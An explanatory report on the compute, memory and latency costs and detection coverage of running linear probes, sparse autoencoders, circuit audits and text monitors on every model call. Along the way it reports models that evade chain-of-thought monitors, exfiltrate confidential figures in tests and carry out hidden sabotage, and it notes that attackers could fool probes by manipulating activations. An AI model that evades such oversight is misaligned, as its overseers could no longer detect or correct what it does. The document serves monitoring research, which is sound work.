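# Cost and coverage of running interpretability checks on every model call

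## What does an interpretability check read, and what does "coverage" mean?

An interpretability check (an *internals check*, for short) uses the numbers a language model computes while producing an answer to judge whether something harmful is happening. For example, a user might be seeking help breaking into a company's network, or an agent might be switching off logging it was told to leave alone. Most safeguards instead examine text: the request, the reply, and any reasoning the model wrote in between. Google already runs internals checks on user-facing versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI added "activation classifiers" for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

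The cheapest of these checks adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, while the most thorough can take an analyst hours for a single answer. An operator with a fixed budget therefore has to decide which checks to run on every answer and which to run on only a sample, and that choice determines which kinds of misbehaviour go undetected.

### One model call

A *model call* is one request to a model and the response it generates. The model receives text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to the vector. The vector that leaves a layer is the token's *activation* at that layer. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026), a paper on low-cost monitoring, uses Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. In that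 model, each token produces 42 vectors, or about 150,000 numbers.

The call has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in one pass and produces the first token of the response. In the second, called decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, with a separate pass through all 42 layers for each. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps some information about earlier tokens in the key–value (KV) cache on the accelerator chip. It does not keep the activations, which serving software normally overwrites once the next layer has used them.

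What a check can prevent depends on whether it reads the prompt or the response. A check on the prompt can finish before the user sees any output, so it can block the entire response. A check on the response must either run during decoding or wait until the end, when an agent with access to tools may already have caused harm.

A service might handle 10 million calls a day, each of 1,000 tokens (prompt and response together), on a model the size of Gemma-2-9B. The model has about 9.24 billion parameters (learned weights), and a forward pass takes roughly two FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per parameter for each token. This is about 18.5 billion FLOPs per token and 18.5 trillion per call. Saving every activation at two bytes a number would take some 300 megabytes per call and 3 petabytes a day. In practice, a check must either read the activations as the model produces them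 or recover them later by *replay*, which means running the stored text through the model again and takes another 18.5 trillion FLOPs per call.

Suppose also, to keep the numbers round, that one call in a million is bad, which makes ten a day. The real rate surely varies a great deal with the service and with what its operator counts as bad.

### Three checks on activations, and one on text

The simplest internals check is a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the products. On the example model that means 3,584 weights and a constant. For a prompt of n tokens, Kramár and colleagues write the averaged version as

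$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of token j at one chosen layer and $w$ holds the weights. If the score, after adding the constant, passes a threshold, the check flags the call. To train the probe, researchers run prompts with known labels (harmful or harmless) through the model, save the activations at that layer, and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups. The technique goes back to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. It is cheap because the model has to compute every $x_j$ anyway, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. The drawback is that single positions in an activation vector seldom match any concept a person would recognise, and a list of 3,584 weights tells a reviewer very little about why the probe fired.

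A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to fix that. It is a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the 3,584 numbers into a much longer list of features (16,384 in the SAEs that Spanioli and David use as their baseline), nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Its decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few that are active. Many features correspond to something a person can name. One illustration in *GATEWATCH* shows a feature that activates on the language of offers, such as "free" and "prize". The names usually come from another language model, though, and some are vague or wrong. Each layer needs its own SAE. Judging a call requires a separate classifier, called an *SAE probe*, which is trained on the SAE's features.

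Neither of these establishes what caused an output. A feature for deception may be active because the model is deceiving someone or because the user asked for a summary of *Othello*, a play about deception. A *circuit audit* looks for the cause. The analyst picks one output, traces back through the layers to diagram which features contributed to it and by what route, and tests the diagram by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the output changes. A person or an AI system then has to interpret the diagram. This can take hours for one call, but the analyst can, at least in principle, find a cause that nobody had thought to train a classifier for.

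The alternative to all three is a *text monitor*, a separate language model that reads the prompt and response and judges them. Kramár and colleagues build theirs by adding the user's text to a fixed set of instructions and parsing the verdict. A text monitor needs no access to activations and no training run, and an operator can make it check for a new kind of misbehaviour by rewriting the instructions. But it is a full language model, and running one as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. Some developers accept this cost. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost".

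### Why look inside at all

A text monitor can only check what appears in the text. Current models write out their reasoning before the answer, in a chain of thought, and for some years this has been the best way to see what they are doing. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a position paper on the chain of thought, which Crouse (2025) summarised for the trade press in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*. The researchers thought it valuable for spotting an intent to misbehave, but warned that the reasoning might not stay visible.

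Astra is the clearest sign so far that this worry was justified. OpenAI reports in its overview that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a group of tests in which a monitor model answered questions about what Astra had done on a task, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw the model's reasoning alone, its actions alone, or everything. It did worse on Astra than on another model, Sol, at most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the reasoning, and it generally did worse when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one scenario, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra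 scored as more monitorable because it hid them more clumsily.

Shorter chains of thought explain most of the decline. Astra writes less than Sol, more of its chains are empty or nearly so, and in several of the tests the gap between the models largely closes when their chains are equally long. This looks more like Astra needing less written reasoning than like concealment. In support of this, the news outlet Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour without writing any reasoning. But in two of the tests, OpenAI found that Astra remained harder to monitor even at longer, matched lengths. The experimenters' change to the task had shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change.

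OpenAI also tested how well models could control their chain of thought by imposing arbitrary rules on it, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters. In chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

Text monitors can still be useful. OpenAI says its findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it told the model to evade the monitors. When it told GPT-6 Astra to carry out hidden sabotage, a sensitive monitor built for that test and given the full record missed almost nothing. Still, models seem to be getting better at evading monitors. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra as reporting that it evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

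The argument for internals checks is that whatever a model works out without writing it down still has to pass through its activations. This is a good reason to look there, but whether a particular probe will find the evidence has to be tested.

### What a check costs

"Cheap" can mean several things, and a check that is cheap in one respect may be expensive in another.

- FLOPs are the extra arithmetic. The natural yardstick is the 18.5 billion per token that the model spends on its own work.
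- Accelerator memory holds the check's weights and anything it must remember about each open request. The check shares that memory with the KV cache, and Spanioli and David point out that a large SAE encoder leaves less room for the cache, which can limit how many requests a server handles at once, or how long they can be.
- Delay to the first token arises when a check on the prompt must reach a verdict before the response starts.
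- Delay per later token arises when a check reads the response during decoding. One extra millisecond per token adds half a second to a 500-token reply.
- Training the check takes labelled examples and compute. A probe fits the activations of one particular model, so a new model version generally means retraining. Long inputs can make this a large item: Kramár and colleagues found that training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.
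- Human time goes into labelling examples, reviewing flagged calls and interpreting circuits.

Delay differs from the other overheads because spending more money doesn't always remove it. An operator can rent more chips to recover lost throughput, but a check that must finish before the first token appears will delay that token however many chips the operator rents.

### Recall, false alarms and coverage

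A check's *recall* is the share of bad calls in a test set that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless calls that it flags. Both depend heavily on which calls are in the set. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, as a text monitor for requests to help with cyberattacks. Its recall was 91% on short, plainly worded attacks and 79% on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

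The practical effect of those rates depends on the *base rate*, the share of all calls that are bad. If one call in a million is bad, a false positive rate of 0.3% produces 30,000 false alarms a day on the example service, while the check catches about nine bad calls. A reviewer would have to go through about 3,300 flagged calls to find each bad one. This is why Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the thresholds for their probes.

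*Coverage* is the share of all misbehaving calls on the service, whatever the kind of misbehavior, that a check detects. A check can run on every call and still have low coverage. For example, the Gemini probes read one layer from the middle of the model, process the user's input but not the response, and look only for cyber misuse. If a user makes an innocent request and the model then sabotages the work, such a probe has almost no chance of catching it, even though it ran on the call. Astra's monitoring has a different limit, since it runs on every call that uses tools but not on other calls.

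One way to put this together is to split the bad calls by kind:

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_k p_k\,e_k\,r_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of bad calls that are of kind k, $e_k$ is the share of those calls that the check runs on, and $r_k$ is its recall on the calls it runs on, given the tokens and layers it reads. Suppose four of the ten bad calls a day are requests for help with a cyberattack and six are something else. A cyber probe with 90% recall, running on all traffic, catches 3.6 of the ten on average, so its coverage is 36%. A flawless circuit audit of one random call in a thousand has $r_k=1$ for every kind, but its coverage is 0.1%.

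Developers can measure $r_k$ on test sets, and they choose $e_k$ themselves. The mix of misbehaviour, $p_k$, is much harder to estimate, because an operator sees only the bad calls that a check or user has caught, and those over-represent the kinds that existing checks look for.

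## What does it cost to run a linear probe on every call?

In arithmetic, a linear probe costs almost nothing. Each number in an activation vector takes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. For a model with L layers, each producing a vector of d numbers per token, a probe that reads every layer takes

$$C_{\text{probe}}=2Ld$$

Gemma-2-9B, the example model, has 42 layers, each with 3,584 activations per token. A linear probe that reads every layer uses 2 × 42 × 3,584, or about 301,000, FLOPs per token. The model itself uses about 18.5 billion FLOPs per token, so the probe adds 0.0016%. A probe that reads only one layer adds 7,168 FLOPs, or 0.00004%.

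The example service handles 10 million calls a day. Running the all-layer probe on all of them takes as much arithmetic as serving about 160 calls, and running a one-layer probe takes as much as serving four. An operator could run a thousand one-layer probes, each trained on a different kind of misbehaviour, and add about 0.04% to the model's arithmetic.

The probe's share of compute shrinks as models get wider. A transformer with L layers of width d has very roughly 12Ld² weights and uses two FLOPs per weight, or 24Ld² FLOPs per token. Dividing the probe's 2Ld FLOPs by this gives a share of 1/(12d). For Gemma's width of 3,584, that is 0.0023%, a little above the true figure because Gemma's layers have more weights than this estimate. The share is higher in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, but still tiny.

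The all-layer probe also needs little memory. Its weights, about 150,000 of them, take up 300 kilobytes of accelerator memory, compared with about 18 gigabytes for the model's own weights. Training the probe takes more computation than running it. To train on 70,000 labelled prompts of 1,000 tokens each, a developer has to run the model once on every prompt to collect its activations, which takes as much arithmetic as 0.7% of a day's traffic.

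### Checking the published figures

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on blocking requests for help with weapons, makes the same calculation for a larger model. It compares an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B with a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B. With an assumed 46 layers and a width of 4,096, the probe would take 377,000 FLOPs per token. The classifier would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

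The paper's dimensions don't match Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376 according to the configuration on its page at Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models. The older Gemma 2 27B does have 46 layers, but a copy of its configuration, also on Hugging Face, gives a width of 4,608, so the paper's width fits neither model. The paper's figure for the classifier is consistent with the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which puts the 4B model's language parameters at about 3.9 billion, or 7.8 billion FLOPs per token. With the right dimensions, the probe needs 667,000 FLOPs, about 12,000 times fewer than the classifier. The correction nearly halves the probe's advantage but doesn't change the conclusion.

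Probes also differ in how they combine token scores into one result for the call. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four methods, using probes on a single layer of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Their cost formulas are below, where d is the width, n is the number of tokens in the call and P is the number of parameters in a text monitor. The third column gives their estimates for calls averaging about 440 tokens, and the last column applies the formulas to the example service, with 1,000 tokens per call.

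| Check | FLOPs per call | Qwen2.5-32B | Example service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe: scores only the final token | 2d | 10,200 | 7,200 |
| Mean probe: averages the vectors, then scores the average | nd + 2d | 2.3 million | 3.6 million |
| Rolling probe: scores every token, then takes the highest 16-token average | 2nd + 2n | 4.5 million | 7.2 million |
| Attention probe: scores every token and learns how much weight to give each | 4nd + 5n | 9.1 million | 14.3 million |
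| Text monitor with 4 billion parameters | 2Pn | 3.4 trillion | 8 trillion |

The mean probe needs half as much computation as the rolling probe because it only sums the vectors as they arrive and multiplies once at the end. The attention probe needs two weighted sums per token, one for the score and one for the weight. Even the attention probe adds less than a ten-thousandth of a percent to the cost of a call on the example service, so an operator can choose among probes on accuracy alone. By comparison, the 4-billion-parameter text monitor would add 43% to that cost.

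The memory a probe needs between tokens can matter slightly more, since a server may have hundreds of requests open at once. A rolling average over 16 tokens requires storing the last 16 scores for each request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers train their probe with a 16-token window but run it with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a single stored number.

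All these formulas count only what the probe does once it has the activations. Guan and colleagues say so explicitly, treating the activations as a by-product of generating the response. In practice, obtaining the activations takes more resources than running the probe on them.

### Getting activations out of a serving engine

A company that serves a model to many users runs it inside a serving engine, software that groups requests into batches and keeps the accelerator busy. Engines get much of their speed by recording the sequence of operations for one step as a *CUDA graph*, which the accelerator replays without waiting for instructions from the CPU. They also fuse neighbouring operations, so that some intermediate results never reach the accelerator's main memory.

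Researchers usually read activations with a *hook*, a piece of Python code attached to a layer that runs each time the layer finishes. This works well in a laboratory, but in a serving engine a hook returns control to the CPU at every layer, and the engine can no longer replay its recorded graph. If the hook also copies the activations to CPU memory and waits for the copy to finish, the model sits idle during the wait.

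Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured how much this slows a service down. They served three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, using prompts from real chatbot conversations. Each run lasted 30 seconds, with requests arriving at random at an average rate of between 1 and 256 a second. Every tool they compared had to copy every layer's activations to CPU memory.

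The simplest approach, adding hooks to vLLM with the vLLM-Hook plug-in, was slow even on a nearly idle server. At one request a second, the median time to the first token was 10 to 15 times that of unmodified vLLM, and each later token took five to eight times as long. The first range doesn't quite match the reported times, which are 152 to 252 milliseconds with the plug-in and 12 to 34 without. A model that took 34 milliseconds without the plug-in can have slowed down by a factor of about seven at most. Few operators would accept even that. A debugging feature in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own engine, did better but still took about twice as long per token as plain vLLM (9.3 milliseconds against 4.5 on the smallest model).

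The researchers' own tool, DMI-Lib, avoids most of the delay by making the copy part of the recorded graph. When the model reaches a chosen point, the accelerator copies the activation into a reserved buffer in its own memory and continues to the next operation. A separate CPU process empties the buffer in the background. At up to 16 requests a second, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per output token and left the time to the first token close to normal. On Llama-3.1-8B, a token took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 7.0, which adds 0.15 seconds to a 500-token reply.

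In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, the full tool slowed prefill by 1.4% and decoding by 5.1%. Replacing the buffer with Python hooks raised the slowdown to 22% for prefill and 64% for decoding. Nearly all of that was due to slower computation rather than moving data, so most of the slowdown came from breaking the engine's optimisations. FLOPs are also a poor guide to delay, since copying a vector involves no arithmetic.

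The buffer takes accelerator memory that the KV cache could otherwise use. With 2 gigabytes set aside on an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100, the largest batch of Qwen3-14B requests that the server could handle fell from 124 to 116.

These results come from the tool's own developers, who tested it on models far smaller than those the largest AI companies serve. In a separate offline test, the overhead was between 1.7% and 3.3% when Qwen3-14B was split across up to four accelerators, which suggests that the method can work on models too big for one chip.

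### Scoring inside the engine or exporting the activations

DMI-Lib sends every activation vector to the CPU, where other software can store or analyse it. A probe doesn't need this, because the engine can compute the weighted sum on the accelerator, as one more operation in the recorded graph, and send out only the score.

Exporting all layers would move the example service's full 3 petabytes of activations a day. A probe score takes four bytes, so keeping one for every token would come to 40 gigabytes a day, and keeping only the highest score in each call would come to 40 megabytes.

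The speed of the link between the accelerator and the CPU also sets a hard limit on export. Yu and colleagues deliberately exceeded it by capturing 325 points in the model, including its attention patterns (tables of how strongly each token draws on every other), while the model only processed prompts. Processing took roughly seven to eight times as long, and a larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. When they let DMI-Lib skip capturing some requests entirely, the overhead fell from 692% to 56%. An operator relying on exported activations could therefore lose coverage at the busiest times of day. A probe inside the engine sends so little data that it should never reach this limit.

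None of the tests by Yu and colleagues scored activations inside the engine, so they don't directly measure the overhead of a probe that does. They do give a rough upper limit for a well-built one, because DMI-Lib interrupts the model at every layer and also moves the data. Beyond that overhead, a probe mostly takes engineering time. Somebody has to add it to the model's code, check that it survives compilation, and repeat the work when the model or the engine changes.

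Anyone running a probe also has to check that it doesn't change the model's output. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, DMI-Lib read the vectors passed between layers, which most probes use, and the output stayed identical bit for bit. Reading some of the quantities inside the attention mechanism changed the output slightly, because the engine could no longer fuse the operations before and after them, which changed the rounding.

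Exporting full activations is still worthwhile for some purposes. Researchers need them to train new probes, and an investigator may want them for a suspicious call, but neither purpose requires exporting activations from every call.

### Replaying the text later

An operator that kept no activations can recover them by replaying the call, but the probe then loses most of its compute advantage. On the example service, replaying a call takes 18.5 trillion FLOPs, as many as the original call, while the all-layer probe takes 0.3 billion.

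Because the text already exists, the whole replay runs as prefill, which takes less time than decoding. The replay can also stop at the last layer the probe reads, so a probe on the middle layer needs only about half the pass. But half a pass through the example model still takes more arithmetic than running the 4-billion-parameter text monitor.

Replay makes more sense for a small share of traffic, or for running a newly trained probe on old conversations. Replaying 1% of the example service's calls through the full model would add about 1% to its compute.

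Some operators can't access activations because they use another company's closed model. They could run the text through an open model and probe that model instead, which adds the cost of a forward pass through the open model. The probe then reads the open model's representation of the text rather than the original model's computation. This makes the check a text monitor that uses a probe instead of a written verdict, and it can't detect reasoning that the original model left out of its text.

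Guan and colleagues used probes trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B to judge responses written by two smaller models, feeding each response through the 32B model to get the activations. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a check scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The mean probe scored 0.98 on the 32B model's own responses, 0.84 on responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.78 on those from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. The rolling probe's score fell less, from 0.97 on the 32B model's responses to 0.96 and 0.89 on those from the smaller models. A text monitor that the researchers fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.995, 0.97 and 0.955 on the same three sets of responses.

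Part of that decline must come from the responses themselves, since the text monitor also did worse on them. By the 2Pn formula, passing a 440-token call through the 32B model takes about 28 trillion FLOPs, eight times as many as passing it through the 4-billion-parameter text monitor. The text monitor was also more accurate than any of the probes on both sets of replayed responses.

### What a nearly free check can detect

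The cost of a check has to be weighed against its accuracy. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to do this at Anthropic. The company had been protecting its models with separate classifiers, and using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%. The paper examines how much of this added cost Anthropic could save by reusing what the main model had already computed.

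The researchers trained every check on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, often disguised with ciphers, other languages or known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The test set contained about 6,500 harmful prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions in familiar and unfamiliar disguises, and 2,500 came from people who were paid or invited to break an earlier defence and got a harmful answer. The checks read only the prompt. The researchers scored each check on how many harmful prompts it caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

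For comparison, they trained four separate classifiers from smaller models in the same family. These took 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the guarded model. The methods that reused the guarded model's computation compared with these classifiers as follows.

| Method | Assumed extra compute | Detection on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
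| Moving-average probe: scores each token and takes the peak of a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe: adds a question about harm to the prompt and reads the last token | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retraining a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier | 4.25% (illustrative) | About equal to the 25% classifier |

Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, so the figures marked as illustrative are stand-ins. The 0.1% for a probe is far above what the FLOP formulas give. The suffix probe takes more compute because the model has to process the added question, which also delays the response. The other two probes use only activations the model already produces.

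The researchers describe the moving-average probe as matching a classifier 2% of the main model's size. An operator could get similar detection from a separate classifier for about 2% more compute, so switching to the probe saves about 2% of the bill, no matter how much cheaper the probe is than the classifier. The retrained layer saved more, about 21 percentage points on the assumed costs, because it matched a much more expensive classifier.

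The comparison may also favor the probe. The researchers trained each small classifier on an amount of data proportional to its size, and they acknowledge that a small model trained for longer would do better. More seriously, nobody had attacked the probes. The people who wrote the adversarial prompts were trying to defeat other classifiers on other models and didn't know about the probes. A probe may be easier to fool than a separate classifier, because an attacker who manipulates the main model also manipulates the activations that the probe reads.

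*Constitutional Classifiers++* extended the work in 2026 with a probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and follows the response as well as the prompt. Anthropic tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier did.

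Anthropic then ran a probe on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, as the first stage of a two-stage system, and had people attack that system for an estimated 1,700 hours. They found only one serious weakness. This partly fills the gap left by the 2025 study, but the attacks tested both stages together, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work alone.

Guan and colleagues' results on open models support the same conclusion, but their mean probe exceeded its target false positive rate. They set each check's threshold to give 5% false positives on a calibration set containing only 51 harmless responses. On new responses, the probe caught 98.6% of the harmful ones but flagged 19% of the harmless ones. The 4-billion-parameter text monitor caught 96.8% and flagged 5.6%.

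Reviewing false positives can easily take more resources than running the probe. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a probe on the example service would flag 10,000 harmless calls a day. Checking them with a text monitor as large as the main model would take about 60 times as much arithmetic as running the all-layer probe on all 10 million calls. Checking them by hand, at one minute each, would take 167 hours.

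## Which layers and tokens should the check read?

A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B could read any or all of the 42 activation vectors that the model computes for each token. The arithmetic takes so little compute that it hardly affects the choice. Google's probes for Gemini read a single layer halfway through the model, while Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4 reads every layer. The two companies also combine the scores of individual tokens in different ways, and on a long prompt the method can determine whether a probe catches nearly every attack or almost none.

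### One layer or all of them

An all-layer probe has a separate set of weights for each layer and adds up the results. The score for token j is

$$s_j=b+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_\ell^{\top}x_j^{(\ell)}$$

where $x_j^{(\ell)}$ is the token's activation at layer ℓ, $w_\ell$ holds the weights for that layer and b is a constant. A one-layer probe has just one term in the sum.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues also trained versions of their probe on fewer layers and tested them on the same 7,000 or so recorded attacks. Each let through more attacks than the all-layer probe, which missed 1.4%. This is the most direct evidence for reading every layer, though it comes from one model and one kind of misuse. It also doesn't show whether the extra layers hold different information or whether combining more layers just averages out the noise in each one.

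Kramár and colleagues didn't compare their Gemini probes with all-layer probes, which they list as a limitation, so Google's choice of one layer isn't evidence that one layer is enough. Using one layer did make training easier, because the researchers could save the activations to disk once and reuse them for every new probe design. For 70,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens on the example model, one layer's activations would take about 500 gigabytes, while all 42 layers would take 21 terabytes. Anthropic's researchers found that moving so much data took longer than recomputing it, so they reran the model during training and tried several probes at once on the fresh activations.

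*GATEWATCH* offers another comparison, on 24 text-classification tasks such as recognising spam. Its probes are small logical rules over a few SAE features. Spanioli and David built rules for each task in five ways and averaged their accuracy:

| What the rules could use | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Layer 20, last token | 72.8% |
| All 42 layers, last token | 77.1% |
| All 42 layers, all tokens | 79.3% |

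A linear probe would probably gain less than the rules from the extra layers. Each rule uses only a handful of features, so access to 42 layers gives it 42 times as many candidates. A linear probe already uses all 3,584 numbers at layer 20. It scored 83.8% on the same tasks while reading only the last token, which is higher than the rules averaged even when they could use every layer and token.

The rules are more useful as a guide to where in the model the information lies. They used features from 40 of the 42 layers, but 64% of those features came from layers 15 to 26, which make up 29% of the layers. Only 2.7% came from layer 20, about what an even spread would give. The middle of the model looks like a good region to read, but layer 20 doesn't seem special within that region.

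Later layers can work too. In their 2025 study of requests about biological weapons, Cunningham and colleagues found in early experiments that probes stayed accurate through the final layer. They also retrained the model's last layers as a classifier, trying between one and 16 layers, and found no clear gain from retraining more than one.

### What extra layers cost

A serving engine can run an all-layer probe by *buffering* the activations, holding all 42 vectors until the model finishes and then scoring them together. It can also *stream* them, applying the probe's weights for each layer as soon as that layer finishes and keeping only a running total.

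Spanioli and David measured both with 1,000 linear probes at once on Gemma-2-9B, using vLLM and one Nvidia A100. They gave the all-layer probes random weights, since the overhead doesn't depend on the weights' values. The last three columns of the table below compare each set-up with vLLM running no probes. The final column gives the change in the 99th-percentile time per output token at eight requests a second.

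| What the 1,000 probes read | Weights | Memory per open request | KV-cache capacity | Throughput | Slowest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, last token, streamed | 7 MB | none | 99.9% | 98.1% | +0.6% |
| All layers, last token, buffered | 301 MB | none | 94.8% | 92.3% | +4.5% |
| All layers, last token, streamed | 301 MB | none | 99.4% | 95.2% | +10.3% |
| All layers, mean of tokens, buffered | 301 MB | 602 KB | 76.5% | 85.1% | not run |
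| All layers, mean of tokens, streamed | 301 MB | 4 KB | 99.3% | 95.8% | +8.4% |

Buffering the 42 vectors cut throughput by 7.2% before any probe ran, and scoring them with 1,000 probes raised the loss only to 7.7%. An operator with one buffered probe would therefore lose nearly as much throughput as an operator with 1,000.

The buffered and streamed versions use different amounts of memory per request because they average and score in a different order. To average over tokens, the buffered version stores a running average of each layer's whole vector, which takes 42 × 3,584 numbers at four bytes each. The streamed version scores each token first and stores one running average per probe. The verdicts are the same, because the weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums. With last-token probes, streaming gave higher throughput than buffering but slowed the slowest tokens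 more.

A check that reads an early layer produces its score sooner than one that reads a late layer, but this helps little while the model is writing. If a token takes 7 milliseconds, a score from the middle layer arrives 3.5 milliseconds before one from the last layer. Either way, the server has the score before it can release the next token, because that token doesn't exist until the final layer has finished.

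Early layers are more useful for a check on the prompt. A server could stop processing a very long prompt halfway through its forward pass, or start a second check that uses more compute while the model runs the remaining layers. Stopping early would still save very little compute on a service where one call in a million is bad. The main benefit would be an earlier verdict, but the check might read a layer that doesn't yet represent what the prompt means.

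### Does the best layer depend on the behaviour?

The GATEWATCH results suggest that reading all layers improves accuracy, at least for ordinary text classification. With the most accurate construction method and rules of at most five logic gates, moving from layer 20 to all layers raised accuracy on toxic comments from 73% to 86%, but on recognising politicians only from 64.4% to 65.7%. It made almost no difference on a set of reasoning questions, where accuracy rose five points when the rules could also use earlier tokens. For sorting support tickets between IT and human resources, a rule combining a feature from layer 9 with one from layer 41 beat an SAE probe on layer 20 by 10.7 points.

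The differences between tasks are noisy. The test set for toxic comments has 99 examples, so the 13-point gain is about 13 comments. The researchers also selected each rule on just 100 validation examples. More importantly, none of the 24 tasks involves a model misbehaving, so the results can't show whether a probe for deception or sabotage needs different layers from one for cyber misuse.

An operator can compare layers on its own model with fairly little compute, since one set of forward passes provides the activations to train a probe on every layer. With few labelled examples, though, the best of the 42 probes, one per layer, may score highest only by chance. A single probe that reads all the layers avoids the choice, but it has 42 times as many weights to fit to the same examples.

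### From token scores to one verdict

A probe can score every token, but the operator needs a single score for the call. There are several common ways to combine the token scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into a final score f:

- The mean gives every token equal weight: $f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$.
- An exponential moving average blends each new score into a running value, $m_j=\alpha s_j+(1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$ with $m_0=0$, and reports the peak, $f=\max_j m_j$. A larger α makes it react faster and forget sooner.
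- Attention learns a second set of weights, q, for how much each token should count: $f=\sum_j e^{q^{\top}x_j}s_j\,/\,\sum_j e^{q^{\top}x_j}$.
- The maximum uses only the highest-scoring token: $f=\max_j s_j$.
- A rolling window averages every run of M consecutive tokens and takes the highest average: $f=\max_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}s_{t-k}$.

All of these can run while the model generates text. The attention probe can keep the fraction's numerator and denominator as running totals and add one term to each when a new token arrives, so it doesn't need to process the earlier text again.

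To see how they differ, suppose harmless tokens score −1 and a harmful passage contains 20 tokens that each score +4. The check flags any call whose final score is above zero. Also suppose attention has learned to give high-scoring tokens $e^5$ (about 148) times the weight of the others. The table shows the final score for prompts of different lengths that contain the passage, using α = 0.5 for the moving average and a ten-token window. The last column shows the final score for a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores +6.

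| Method | Harmful, 40 tokens | Harmful, 10,000 tokens | Harmful, 100,000 tokens | Harmless, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Attention | 4.0 | 0.15 | −0.86 | −0.90 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Rolling window | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.3 |

The mean flags the harmful passage in the short prompt but misses it in the longer ones, where thousands of harmless tokens dilute it. Attention works on longer prompts than the mean does, but every harmless token keeps a little weight, so enough of them eventually outweigh the passage (here, at about 12,000 tokens). The maximum and the moving average flag the passage at every length, but they also flag the harmless prompt because of a single odd token. With α = 0.5, the moving average depends mostly on the last two or three tokens, so it does little to smooth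 out a spike. Only the rolling window classifies all four prompts correctly, because scores must stay high for several tokens to raise its average.

Long prompts also make false alarms more likely with the peak-based methods. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger an alarm, and tokens are independent, the false alarm rate is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

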